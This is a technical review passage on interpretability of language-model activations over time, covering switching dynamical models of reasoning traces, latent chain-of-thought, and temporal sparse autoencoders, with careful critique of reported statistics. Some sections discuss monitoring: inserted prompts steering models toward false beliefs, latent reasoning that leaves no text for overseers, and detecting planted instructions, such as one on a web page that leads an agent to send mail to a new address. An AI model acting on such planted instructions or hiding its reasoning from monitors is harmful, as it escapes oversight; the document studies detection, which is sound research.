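Choosing a regime after seeing the state it is meant to predict can badly inflate prediction scores. Suppose the states are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so earlier states don't help predict later ones. Two regimes that always predict 0.8 and −0.8 would still explain 64 percent of the variance if we picked the better regime after seeing each state. The effect is usually smaller with a few regimes in many dimensions, but a fair forecast can still use only earlier states.

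### Four regimes in reasoning traces

Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 reasoning traces from eight models. The traces contained about 40,000 transitions, or about four each. A single linear map explained 51 percent of the variance in the next state. Its errors formed several clusters, which Carson and Reisizadeh take as evidence of separate regimes. But the corpus combined different models and benchmarks. If the typical size of the errors differed between models, the pooled errors could form several clusters even if no trace changed regime.

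They reduced the activations to 40 principal components, partly to make the calculation manageable, and this kept about half the variance. They then fitted mixtures of normal distributions to the errors. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, favoured four regimes. They suggest that these correspond to phases such as breaking down a problem, putting together an answer, exploring, and getting stuck, but they report no comparison with labelled sentences.

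Their comparison on held-out traces shows what each part of the model contributes:

| Model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 components | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, full activations | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 components | 0.58 |
| One linear map, full activations | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each adding only a constant to the state | 0.35 |

The rise from 0.58 to 0.74 is the best measure of what switching adds, because both models use the same components. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.68 for the four-regime model.) The paper reports no identity baseline, which would assume no change between states, but this baseline is the special case of the last model where every constant is zero. It would therefore probably have scored no more than about 0.35, so the linear maps seem to capture more than similarity between neighbouring states.

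The forecasts may have used information from later states. The paper describes the regime probabilities as based on the states so far, but also as the output of the forward-backward algorithm, which uses later states. If later states did affect the probabilities, the benefit of switching between regimes is smaller than it appears.

The researchers also trained a switching model on Llama-2-70B's answers to maths problems and applied it to Mistral-7B. It scored 0.73 on Llama-2-70B and 0.48 on Mistral-7B. Llama-2-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions and Mistral-7B's have 4,096, and the paper doesn't explain how they matched the two spaces.

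### Leading a model towards false beliefs

In the test most relevant to monitoring, Carson and Reisizadeh had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT write about 50 sentences of reasoning at a time on twelve misinformation themes. In some traces, they inserted prompts that pushed the model towards a false claim. At every step, they asked the model whether the claim was true and computed a belief score, the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

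The scores mostly stayed near 0 or jumped to near 1, so the researchers used three regimes: factual, transitional and misinformed. The switching model reached an $R^2$ of 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma. It also predicted whether the final belief score would be above one half, with 88 percent accuracy for Llama and 85 percent for Gemma. The inserted prompts made a move into the misinformed regime much more likely.

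The size of the switching model's advantage over simpler models is uncertain, because the paper reports an $R^2$ of about 0.45 for a single linear map in the text but 0.35 and 0.33 in the table. The paper doesn't compare the switching model with a rule that predicts a false belief whenever a trace contains an inserted prompt, or with a static probe trained on the belief scores, though either might do well. It also doesn't report how early in a trace the switching model could predict the outcome, which would determine how useful it is as a warning.

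### Base models and reasoning models

Harrasse and colleagues used switching models to study how training for reasoning changes language models. They compared three base models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and also compared Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. The traces came from three mathematical benchmarks and one broader exam.

To compress the activations, they adapted CEBRA, a method from neuroscience. It trains an encoder to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors $z$, by minimising

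$$-\log\frac{e^{z_t\cdot z_+/\tau}}{e^{z_t\cdot z_+/\tau}+\sum_- e^{z_t\cdot z_-/\tau}}.$$

Here $z_+$ represents a neighbouring sentence from the same trace, the vectors $z_-$ represent distant sentences or sentences from other problems, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes them. The researchers then fitted regimes to the compressed traces using EM and chose the number of regimes using BIC.

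They measured persistence, the share of steps on which the regime stays the same, and the effective number of regimes, which counts rarely used regimes less. They also measured how much each regime's transition probabilities differ from random switching, where every regime is equally likely to come next. The last column below is an additional calculation.

| Model | Effective regimes | Persistence | Distance from random switching | Persistence − 1/regimes |
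|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B, base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B, base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 32B, base | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ 32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

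The distance from random switching was greater in all four reasoning models, which Harrasse and colleagues call their most consistent evidence of richer organisation. But the values in the last column match this distance to within 0.02. With $K$ regimes, if each persists with probability $p$ and every transition to a different regime has a probability below $1/K$, the distance is exactly $p-1/K$. At a persistence of 0.8, the distance rises from 0.3 with two regimes to 0.6 with five. The measure therefore adds almost no information beyond the first two columns.

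The number of regimes that BIC selects may depend on trace length. BIC's penalty for an extra regime grows with the logarithm of the number of transitions, while the improvement in fit grows roughly in proportion to the number of transitions. Reasoning models usually write longer traces, so BIC can select more regimes for them even if the underlying dynamics are similar.

Comparisons with the number of regimes fixed at five are more convincing. Persistence was then higher in the reasoning model for all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It was also higher on only the maths problems that both models had solved. In Qwen 14B, the average regime lasted 2.9 sentences in the base model and 8.7 in the reasoning model. Trace length could explain part of this difference too, because a regime can't last longer than the trace that contains it.

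### What switching adds to prediction

For six of their comparisons, Harrasse and colleagues report how much switching improved the prediction of the next state over a single linear map. The gain in $R^2$ was between 0.035 and 0.116, and it was larger in the base model every time. These gains are small, and the pattern doesn't support the idea that reasoning models depend more on separate regimes.

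The researchers also shuffled the sentences within each trace before fitting the regimes. In Qwen 14B's reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average duration of a regime fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0 and the gain fell from 0.061 to −0.349. The results therefore depend on sentence order, but they could still come from gradual movement through a trace, because dividing a smooth path into sections also produces long-lasting regimes that disappear after shuffling. The large negative gains also need explaining, since a switching model can match a single map by using it in every regime. They may arise because EM maximises likelihood, which doesn't guarantee a good $R^2$.

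Another test randomly reassigned the fitted maps to regimes, which made predictions much worse. This is weak evidence that the regimes are real. EM had matched each step to a map that fitted it, so reassigning the maps would worsen predictions even if the regimes were arbitrary.

### Steering a base model with the regimes

Harrasse and colleagues then tried to transfer the reasoning model's dynamics to the base model. Every 20 tokens, they found the regime closest to the base model's activation and looked up the most likely next regime in the reasoning model. They then pushed the activation in the direction favoured by that next regime's map. They tested this on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, it solved 22 to 60 percent of them at least once in eight new attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

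The baseline for these results is zero, but an unsteered model would probably also solve some of the problems in new attempts. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, it has a 66 percent chance of failing all of its first eight attempts, and then a 34 percent chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. As controls, the experiment needed fresh unsteered attempts and random pushes of the same size as the steering. Also, with a persistence of about 0.8, the most likely next regime is usually the current one, so the steering probably did little to guide the model from one phase to the next.

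A second method, PrefixGuard, starts four solutions, scores each after a quarter of the token budget, and continues the highest-scoring one. It beat a majority vote over several answers in 11 of 12 settings, and its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. But its score combines regime information with a separate measure of reasoning quality taken from the CEBRA vectors, so the gain may not come from the regimes. The researchers don't claim that their findings extend to tool use or agents.

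### Are the regimes discovered or imposed?

EM returns as many regimes as the researcher specifies, and the data may not determine the right number. Harrasse and colleagues prove that extra regimes can be impossible to detect. Suppose a regime has a persistence of 0.9. We can replace it with two identical copies and choose between them with equal probability whenever the original would have continued. Every sequence of activations keeps the same probability, but each copy has a persistence of 0.45.

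The effective number of regimes also varied between benchmarks. At the same layer of the Qwen 14B reasoning model, it was 3.0 on one mathematical benchmark and 7.4 on another, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed set of reasoning phases.

Regimes were also shorter-lived when the projection used PCA instead of CEBRA, although predictions were sometimes about as good. CEBRA's training objective favours persistence because it places neighbouring sentences close together. As a control, Harrasse and colleagues trained it on random pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same trace. Persistence remained higher in the reasoning models in all 12 settings, so the difference between models doesn't depend on pairing neighbours. However, the encoder still learned to group sentences by trace, which may make regimes last longer.

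To check whether regimes were consistent across benchmarks, the researchers compared transition matrices after finding the best match between regimes. Similarity was at least 0.85 for three of the four benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means identical. But high persistence alone produces high similarity. Two matrices with four regimes and a persistence of 0.8 would score 0.80 even if a switch from any given regime never led to the same next regime in both.

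The researchers named the regimes afterwards. A language model labelled each sentence with a stage of reasoning, and the researchers counted how many sentences from each stage fell in each regime. In the smallest reasoning model, one regime contained 78 percent of the sentences about uncertainty and 68 percent of those about self-checking. This suggests a link, but a regime that covers most of a trace will contain most sentences of every kind. The share of each regime's sentences that belonged to each stage would be more informative.

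### Finding the same phases with static features

Static methods can find similar phases without modelling how activations change. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained small sparse autoencoders on sentence-level activations and used the features to classify reasoning behaviours. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) also treats directions in a sparse autoencoder as behaviours.

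Once reasoning steps are grouped by behaviour, researchers can model their order by counting how often one behaviour follows another. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clusters the steps, fits a Markov chain to the transitions between clusters, and summarises each cluster's meaning by hand. *PRISM* (2026) instead uses a language model to sort each step into one of four predefined categories, such as "analysis and computation" or "uncertainty and verification", and describes the sequence with a Markov chain. These categories have clear meanings from the start, but the method can't discover new ones.

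These simpler methods also provide phases, persistence and transition probabilities. A switching model adds a linear map within each phase, and using one should require evidence that the maps improve predictions or reveal something the phase labels don't. Neither Carson and Reisizadeh nor Harrasse and colleagues compare their predictions with those of static clusters linked by a Markov chain.

Static features have also produced causal evidence. Venhoff and colleagues added directions for particular behaviours to base models and used a classifier to decide when to apply them. This recovered about 76 percent of the performance gap between base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 percent for versions trained to imitate another model's reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation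 adds new ones. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewards for complete solutions encourage persistent regimes, but three of their four reasoning models learned by imitation, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to those three.

### Latent reasoning and real recurrence

In written reasoning, only the sampled token passes from the top of the activation grid back to the bottom. Models that reason in continuous vectors, a method known as latent chain-of-thought, pass on the hidden state itself:

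$$h_t=F(\text{prompt},e_1,\dots,e_t),\qquad e_{t+1}=g(h_t).$$

The function $g$ either copies the hidden state or applies a learned transformation. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that such reasoning leaves no text for a person to read. A monitor would have to use the vectors.

Here each state helps cause the next, which isn't true of neighbouring activations at one layer in ordinary generation. But each step can also attend to the prompt and all earlier vectors, so the recurrence is not a map from one state to the next. Looped language models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, come closer to such a map. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats reaching a stable fixed point as the sign that the reasoning is complete.

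Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fixed the prompt and fed a single vector back into the model at each step, the average of all token vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities. This vector was the only thing carried from one step to the next, so Jones could calculate the system's derivatives from the network without fitting a map to recorded states. Changing the sampling temperature or adding a steering vector moved the system between repeating text and chaos. Jones notes that ordinary generation, in which the context grows, is a different system.

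Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied two latent reasoning methods, CODI and COCONUT, in GPT-2 Small. Each model took six latent steps to solve a problem from GSM8K. The researchers measured the size of each step, the angle between successive steps, and a substitute for the Lyapunov exponent:

$$\lambda_t=\log\frac{\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|}{\|z_t-z_{t-1}\|}.$$

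CODI's steps became shorter, while COCONUT's lengthened sharply at one point in the middle. Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that CODI behaves like a stable attractor and COCONUT like an unstable, expanding system.

The formula doesn't justify this conclusion, because a Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two nearby paths separate, while $\lambda_t$ compares successive steps on one path. The values of $\lambda_t$ add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the last step's length to the first's. On a long chaotic path that stays within a bounded region, the average of $\lambda_t$ therefore approaches zero, even though the true exponent is positive.

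They also applied DMD to each path and plotted the states along two modes. CODI's states formed two tight groups, while COCONUT's spread out. But six states give only five transitions in 768 dimensions, so a linear map can usually fit them exactly, whatever their order. The interpretation of path length is also inconsistent. In the discussion, shorter paths are associated with correct answers in CODI, but the appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers under both methods.

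A more direct test added noise to the input and ran the models again. In versions of CODI and COCONUT with extra training on written reasoning steps, a little noise moved the latent states further when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This test measures sensitivity to changes in the input, not to changes in the latent state.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared CODI and COCONUT with a control that replaced the recurrent vectors with learned tokens. The control showed some of the same patterns that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of latent reasoning, so those patterns don't require recurrence. When the researchers removed the latent steps, COCONUT's accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 percent on arithmetic but barely changed on a task about paths through a graph, from 98.0 to 97.8 percent.

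They then tested whether earlier latent states could predict the next one on held-out problems. On the graph task, copying the previous state worked about as well as any fitted map for both CODI and COCONUT. On arithmetic, the task where the latent steps affected both models' answers, copying failed, a small neural network predicted best, and a linear map came close behind.

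## Sparse features with time built in

A switching model finds phases in a model's reasoning, but someone has to name them. Sparse autoencoders provide features that people can name, but they encode each token separately. Since November 2025, several groups have tried to get nameable features that also capture structure over time by changing how a sparse dictionary treats the tokens around each activation. Some changed only the training loss, while others added memory to the code or encoded whole passages instead of tokens.

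### Rewarding agreement between neighbours

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* starts from the idea that the meaning of a text changes slowly while its grammar changes at every word. In a paragraph about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, but a feature for plural nouns should switch on and off.

The Temporal SAE reserves 20 percent of its dictionary for high-level features and leaves the rest for low-level ones. Its loss has three terms:

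$$\mathcal L=\|h_t-\hat h_t^{\text{high}}\|^2+\|h_t-\hat h_t\|^2+\alpha C.$$

The first makes the high-level features reconstruct the activation $h_t$ as well as they can alone. The second lets the low-level features fill in what is missing. The third is a contrastive loss. For text $i$ in a batch of $N$ texts, it is

$$C_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}},$$

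plus the same expression with the two tokens exchanged. Here $z$ contains only the high-level features. The loss falls when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it more than they resemble those of other texts.

The comparison with other texts prevents a trivial solution in which the features are the same everywhere. In a batch of two texts, if the features are identical at neighbouring tokens and share nothing with the other text, the loss is $-\ln\frac{e}{e+1}$, or about 0.31. If the features are the same everywhere, the loss is $-\ln\frac12$, or about 0.69, which is as high as for features that change completely at every token.

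The researchers trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features, 20 of them active per token. Reconstruction was hardly worse, with the Temporal SAE explaining 75 percent of the variance on Gemma, compared with 76 percent for a BatchTopK autoencoder. Probes on the Temporal SAE's features were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. The improvement on subjects is more informative than the one on questions, which is unsurprising because the contrastive loss trains features to tell one text from another.

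An ablation on Pythia supports the contrastive design. Replacing it with a simple penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens lowered probe accuracy by 0.07 for subjects and 0.10 for questions. Comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour raised accuracy by 0.11 for questions but lowered it by 0.10 for parts of speech.

It is less certain that the two groups of features differ in speed. The researchers measured the largest jump each feature made between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so a lower score means a smoother feature. On Pythia, high-level features scored 0.09 and low-level ones 0.17. When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAE on the same model and layer, the order reversed, with 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for low-level ones. On Gemma, both teams got 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15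 for low-level ones.

The Temporal SAE uses time only during training. The finished encoder reads one activation at a time, so the method is still static. The contrastive loss also treats neighbouring activations symmetrically, so training on reversed sequences would teach the SAE the same thing. The SAE can therefore learn that a feature lasts, but not that one feature tends to follow another.

Even so, steadier features can be easier to use. The researchers compared the answers that people had chosen and rejected in a dataset for training harmless assistants. Features for crime and violence were more active in rejected answers, but so were features for formal language and quotations. The latter led them to a flaw in the data: rejected answers tended to be longer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applied a single Temporal SAE to a model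 at successive stages of reinforcement learning on maths problems. Training on easy problems strengthened features for direct answers and weakened those for deliberate reasoning, while training on problems of medium difficulty strengthened features for both basic computation and multi-step reasoning.

### Separating context from what is new

Lubana and colleagues responded to the independence assumption of ordinary SAEs by giving context its own code. Their Temporal Feature Analysis describes each activation with a predictable part $p_t$ and a new part $n_t$, which share one dictionary:

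$$h_t\approx b+\sum_i(p_{i,t}+n_{i,t})\,\phi_i.$$

An attention layer computes $p_t$ by taking a weighted average of the codes of earlier activations, using a query formed from the present activation. An ordinary sparse encoder then converts whatever this average fails to reconstruct into $n_t$. The sparsity limit applies only to $n_t$, so the method assumes independence over time only for that part.

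The predictable part, $p_t$, shows how much of $h_t$, the activation being explained, resembles earlier activations. This is useful for describing a text. Despite its name, $p_t$ can't forecast $h_t$, because the method needs $h_t$ to compute the query for $p_t$.

On Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part made up 74 to 80 percent of the reconstruction's size but explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance on its own, while the new part explained 64 to 66 percent. One likely reason is that variance excludes the average activation. Much of an activation's size may come from a constant that all tokens share, which is easy to predict from context but carries no information about the text.

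Lubana and colleagues also compared the new and predictable parts with the slow and fast components of the activations. The new part had a similarity of 0.75 to the fast component and 0.19 to the slow one. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.18 to the fast component and 0.75 to the slow one, about twice the 0.35 to 0.37 of ordinary SAEs. Some of the difference comes from the design, because the predictable part is an average over earlier tokens and averaging smooths any sequence. A moving average of ordinary SAE codes would have been a useful comparison.

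The same concern applies to two tests on language. In the first, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event, while the codes of ordinary SAEs had low similarity either way. Grouping tokens by event would be useful for monitoring an agent's run, but smoothing alone would also make tokens from the same stretch of text more alike.

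The second used garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 of them with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat", measuring how similar the average codes were for the subject, verb and object. These similarities were almost the same for both kinds of sentence in the predictable part, while they changed a lot in ordinary SAE codes. The researchers take this stability as a sign that the predictable part captures the correct parse. But a code that responds only weakly to individual words would also be stable, whether or not it contained the parse.

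An intervention gives stronger evidence. In the experiment where the model inferred a three-by-three grid of words from a random walk, the predictable part showed the whole grid, while ordinary SAE codes showed only part of it. The researchers then moved the final activation to another word's position in this representation of the grid. For four of the nine words, the model's predictions shifted to the new word's neighbours. No edit based on the other codes had this effect.

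### One eigenvalue per feature

Both designs require the researcher to decide in advance which part of the code should be slow. The Persistent SAE, which Luo and colleagues introduced in July 2026, learns a separate speed for every feature. A BatchTopK encoder reads the current activation and produces sparse feature strengths $a_{j,t}$, about 20 of them nonzero. Each feature then updates a running state:

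$$z_{j,t}=\lambda_jz_{j,t-1}+(1-\lambda_j)a_{j,t}.$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states, not from the new strengths alone. The persistence coefficient $\lambda_j$ lies between 0 and 0.999. Training adjusts it together with the encoder and decoder, and rewards a long memory only when it improves reconstruction.

Writing all the features together shows the connection with DMD:

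$$z_t=\Lambda z_{t-1}+(I-\Lambda)a_t,\qquad \hat h_t=b+\Phi z_t.$$

$\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of the persistence coefficients $\lambda_j$, and the columns of $\Phi$ are the feature directions. This is a linear dynamical system of the form used in DMD with inputs, where $A=\Lambda$ and $B=I-\Lambda$. Because $\Lambda$ is diagonal, each $\lambda_j$ is an eigenvalue and its mode is a single feature. Unlike an ordinary DMD mode, this mode is easy to label, because researchers can look at the texts that activate the feature.

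As in DMD, a coefficient of 0.99 means a half-life of about 69 tokens. But a long memory also makes a feature slow to respond, because each new strength enters with weight $1-\lambda$. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 at each of the thirty tokens of a planted instruction and 0 afterwards:

| λ | Half-life in tokens | State after one token | State after thirty | State fifty tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
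| 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.92 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The first row is the typical case in Pythia-160M, where the median coefficient was about 0.13. The second is the highest coefficient among the examples that Luo and colleagues published for Gemma-2-2B. The third is only an illustration. Most features of a Persistent SAE have almost no memory, and even the slow examples decay within a few dozen tokens. Training on sequences of 32 or 512 tokens instead of 256 barely changed the distribution of coefficients, so the short memories aren't just a result of short training texts. Larger models had slower features, but even the median of 0.34 in Pythia-12B gives a half-life of less than one token.

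### Measured persistence and learned persistence

The short half-lives are surprising because Luo and colleagues also found that information lasts much longer in the activations themselves. They took ordinary SAEs, waited for a feature to become active, and measured how far later activations still pointed in its direction:

$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb E[\phi_j\cdot h_{t+\tau}\mid j\text{ active at }t]-\mathbb E[\phi_j\cdot h]}{\mathbb E[\phi_j\cdot h_t\mid j\text{ active at }t]-\mathbb E[\phi_j\cdot h]}.$$

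A value of 1 means the whole increase remains after $\tau$ tokens, and 0 means the activation has returned to its average. The control text consisted of sentences joined from different documents, which kept each sentence intact but broke the continuity between sentences.

Persistence fell roughly in proportion to $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents, and with an exponent between −0.87 and −0.92 in shuffled ones. By these curves, 23 percent of the one-token value would remain after 100 tokens of a natural document, compared with less than 2 percent in a shuffled one. The control shows that persistence depends on sentences belonging together. Testing whether their order also matters would require shuffling the sentences within one document.

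The two kinds of persistence differ because $R_j$ measures whether later activations contain the information for any reason, while $\lambda_j$ measures how much an old feature strength helps to reconstruct an activation that the encoder has just read. $R_j$ therefore includes information that is present because attention fetched it again or because the text is still about the same subject. The old feature strength usually helps reconstruction very little, because the activation already contains most of what the past could add. When Luo and colleagues added the previous token's features to the reconstructions of ordinary SAEs, the error fell by at most 0.9 percent, and adding features from unrelated text gave no improvement.

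Features with a higher $\lambda_j$ also had a higher $R_j$, so the coefficients still order features meaningfully. But a coefficient doesn't measure how long the language model retains information. If the published examples are typical, the running state is also too short-lived to explain by itself why, in the same study, slow features kept a prompt injection detectable hundreds of tokens later.

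### What fast and slow features contain

The Persistent SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a BatchTopK autoencoder. It explained 93 percent of the variance on Pythia, compared with 94 percent for BatchTopK, and both explained 73 percent on Gemma. But its decoder has an advantage because old feature strengths linger in the state, which had about 475 nonzero entries on Pythia and 560 on Gemma, while the ordinary code had about 20. Luo and colleagues also tested both decoders using only the 20 largest entries. The Persistent SAE then explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK (92.1 compared with 92.9 percent on Pythia, and 68.9 compared with 71.7 percent on Gemma), so most of the lingering entries evidently contribute little.

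Slow features here are the 1 percent with the highest coefficients, and fast features are the half with the lowest. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict when the feature would be active. The descriptions of fast features scored 0.93 on Pythia and 0.89 on Gemma, and those of slow features scored 0.84 and 0.79. Fast features tended to respond to fixed strings, such as the opening of a patent citation or an SQL command. Slow features covered subjects such as cosmology or ethnic conflict, and they became active more often at punctuation and conjunctions than at nouns. This scoring used only the new strengths $a_{j,t}$, so it didn't test whether people or models could describe the running state.

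To test the state, Luo and colleagues joined segments of exam questions from different subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject at every token. They also tried adding a running average to an already trained ordinary SAE, using either one fixed coefficient or a coefficient learned for each feature. The table gives the AUROC scores for Gemma-2-2B. Results for 1 percent of features use the slowest features if coefficients differ between features, and a random selection otherwise.

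| Representation | AUROC, 1% of features | AUROC, all features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary SAE, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary SAE, λ learned afterwards | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The best evidence for the Persistent SAE's design is that it concentrates information about the subject in just 164 features without using subject labels, and that learning the coefficients after the features didn't achieve this. It therefore matters that the features and their speeds are learned together.

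With all features available, however, the fixed average did better than the Persistent SAE, scoring 0.91 compared with 0.83. Luo and colleagues write that their method outperforms all the averaging baselines, which is true for small sets of features and for the combination of probing and reconstruction, but not for this score. The fixed average reconstructs activations badly because it blurs everything, including what is specific to each token. This is a serious fault if the goal is to explain the activation, but it may not matter for detection. For a researcher who only wants to know what a text has been about, smoothing the output of an existing SAE is a strong alternative that takes very little compute.

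### What a diagonal map leaves out

Since every coefficient is real and not negative, a feature's state can only fade when it receives no input. The spiral used earlier to explain DMD, with eigenvalues of ±0.9i, needs two coordinates that feed into each other, and a diagonal map keeps them separate. A state also can't change sign at every token, because that would require a negative eigenvalue. The Persistent SAE can still reconstruct a repeating pattern, because the encoder can activate the right features each time, but the repetition is then in the inputs to the features' states, and the coefficients contain no information about its period.

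Diagonal maps also exclude interaction between features. Each feature's state fades at its own fixed rate, whatever text comes next. In a run of the hotel agent, a feature for "instruction on a web page" can't gradually turn into one for "sending mail to a new address", and a feature for "the user cancelled this request" can't cancel the state of an earlier feature.

They allow temporary growth of the kind described for DMD. If two features had almost opposite directions and faded at different speeds, the reconstruction could grow for several tokens while both states shrank.

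Luo and colleagues tested whether interactions between features would improve reconstruction by letting each past feature of an ordinary SAE contribute to eight other features as well as to itself. Choosing features that were usually active nearby helped only slightly more than choosing random features with similar directions. Choosing the features with the most similar directions helped more, which suggests that the useful information from the past lies mainly along a feature's own direction. They caution that reconstruction may be too weak a signal to justify modelling interactions. The language model's lower layers have already combined earlier information by the time the SAE receives an activation, so the result of an interaction may appear as a new input.

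### Encoding whole passages

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) questions whether features for concepts should be steady from token to token. In ordinary SAEs, these features are often active at scattered positions rather than on neighbouring tokens, so a loss that rewards smoothness may favour the wrong features. The paper's alternative is to average the activations over a whole span, such as one conversation turn, and train the autoencoder on the averages.

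In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, compared several ways to do this. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and ran Qwen3.5-9B on each chunk separately. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average activations of two neighbouring chunks, and $D(\mu_A)$ is the autoencoder's output for the first, their two basic losses are

$$\|D(\mu_A)-\mu_A\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|D(\mu_A)-\mu_B\|^2.$$

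The Mean-Chunk version uses the first and reconstructs its own input. The Cross-Chunk version uses the second and predicts the neighbour, which should favour information that both chunks share over the exact wording of either. A third version combines the two. All three had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active per chunk. The researchers trained them on the same billion tokens as a BatchTopK autoencoder and a Temporal SAE.

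In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8 percent of Mean-Chunk features represented a consistent concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2 percent for BatchTopK. Cross-Chunk was best at matching two chunks from the same document when they shared few words, ranking the right chunk among its top five candidates 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the Temporal SAE. This test favours Cross-Chunk because it closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training objective. The token-level autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because they had to represent each chunk by an average of token codes, which they were not trained to do.

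The results on reasoning are more interesting for monitoring. A model can revise a plan without using a cue word such as "wait", and often uses "wait" when it isn't revising anything. When Wang and colleagues rewrote passages to remove the cue words but keep the change of plan, Mean-Chunk still detected the change in 66 percent of them, while both token-level methods detected it in less than 5 percent. On the original passages, which covered five kinds of reasoning, the Temporal SAE detected the most.

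Chunk-level autoencoders have less time built in than they appear to. They average over the tokens in each chunk, and an average doesn't depend on order, so they can't represent a change within a chunk. Cross-Chunk predicts each of two neighbouring chunks from the other, so swapping them doesn't change its loss. Averaging also dilutes short events. In a chunk of 512 tokens, a planted instruction of thirty tokens contributes about 6 percent of the average.

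### Decomposing what a recurrent model writes to memory

The running state of a Persistent SAE belongs to the dictionary, and the language model has nothing that corresponds to it. Some newer language models do keep a running state. In layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet, each head has a memory matrix $M_t$, which it updates at every token:

$$M_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)M_{t-1}+\beta_tk_tv_t^\top.$$

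The last term writes the value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$. The bracket partly erases what the memory already held under that key, and the forget gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole memory. Here the previous state helps cause the next one. The map from one state to the next also changes with the text, so the model can forget quickly at one token and slowly at another.

*WriteSAE* (Young, May 2026) trains sparse autoencoders on these memories. At each token, a head writes an outer product of two vectors, which is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same vector. Each dictionary entry, or atom, in WriteSAE has the same form, so it can replace an actual write. For a head with a 128 by 128 memory, an atom of this form takes 256 parameters instead of 16,384.

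Young tested the atoms in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that combines recurrent and attention layers. At 4,851 positions, the experiment replaced what the model had written with the most active atom and let the model continue. In 92.4 percent of cases, the final probabilities were closer to the original ones than when the write was deleted. An atom with a random direction did worse than deletion. Deletion is a weak baseline, though, and the replacement was far from exact. In the middle layer tested, the median divergence from the original probabilities was 0.40 with the atom and 1.09 with deletion.

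We can estimate how long an atom's effect should last from the forget gates. If later keys don't overlap with the atom, the share of it that remains after $n$ tokens is the product of the next $n$ values of $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.99$ throughout, 37 percent would remain after 100 tokens. Young multiplied this share by how strongly a later query reads the atom and how much the atom's content favours a given next token. For eight atoms in one head, this formula predicted the measured changes in the token's score with a median $R^2$ of 0.98 and no fitted parameters. In a broader test of 2,000 cases, which added directions chosen to promote particular tokens, it predicted the sign of the change correctly in 84.6 percent of cases, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16.

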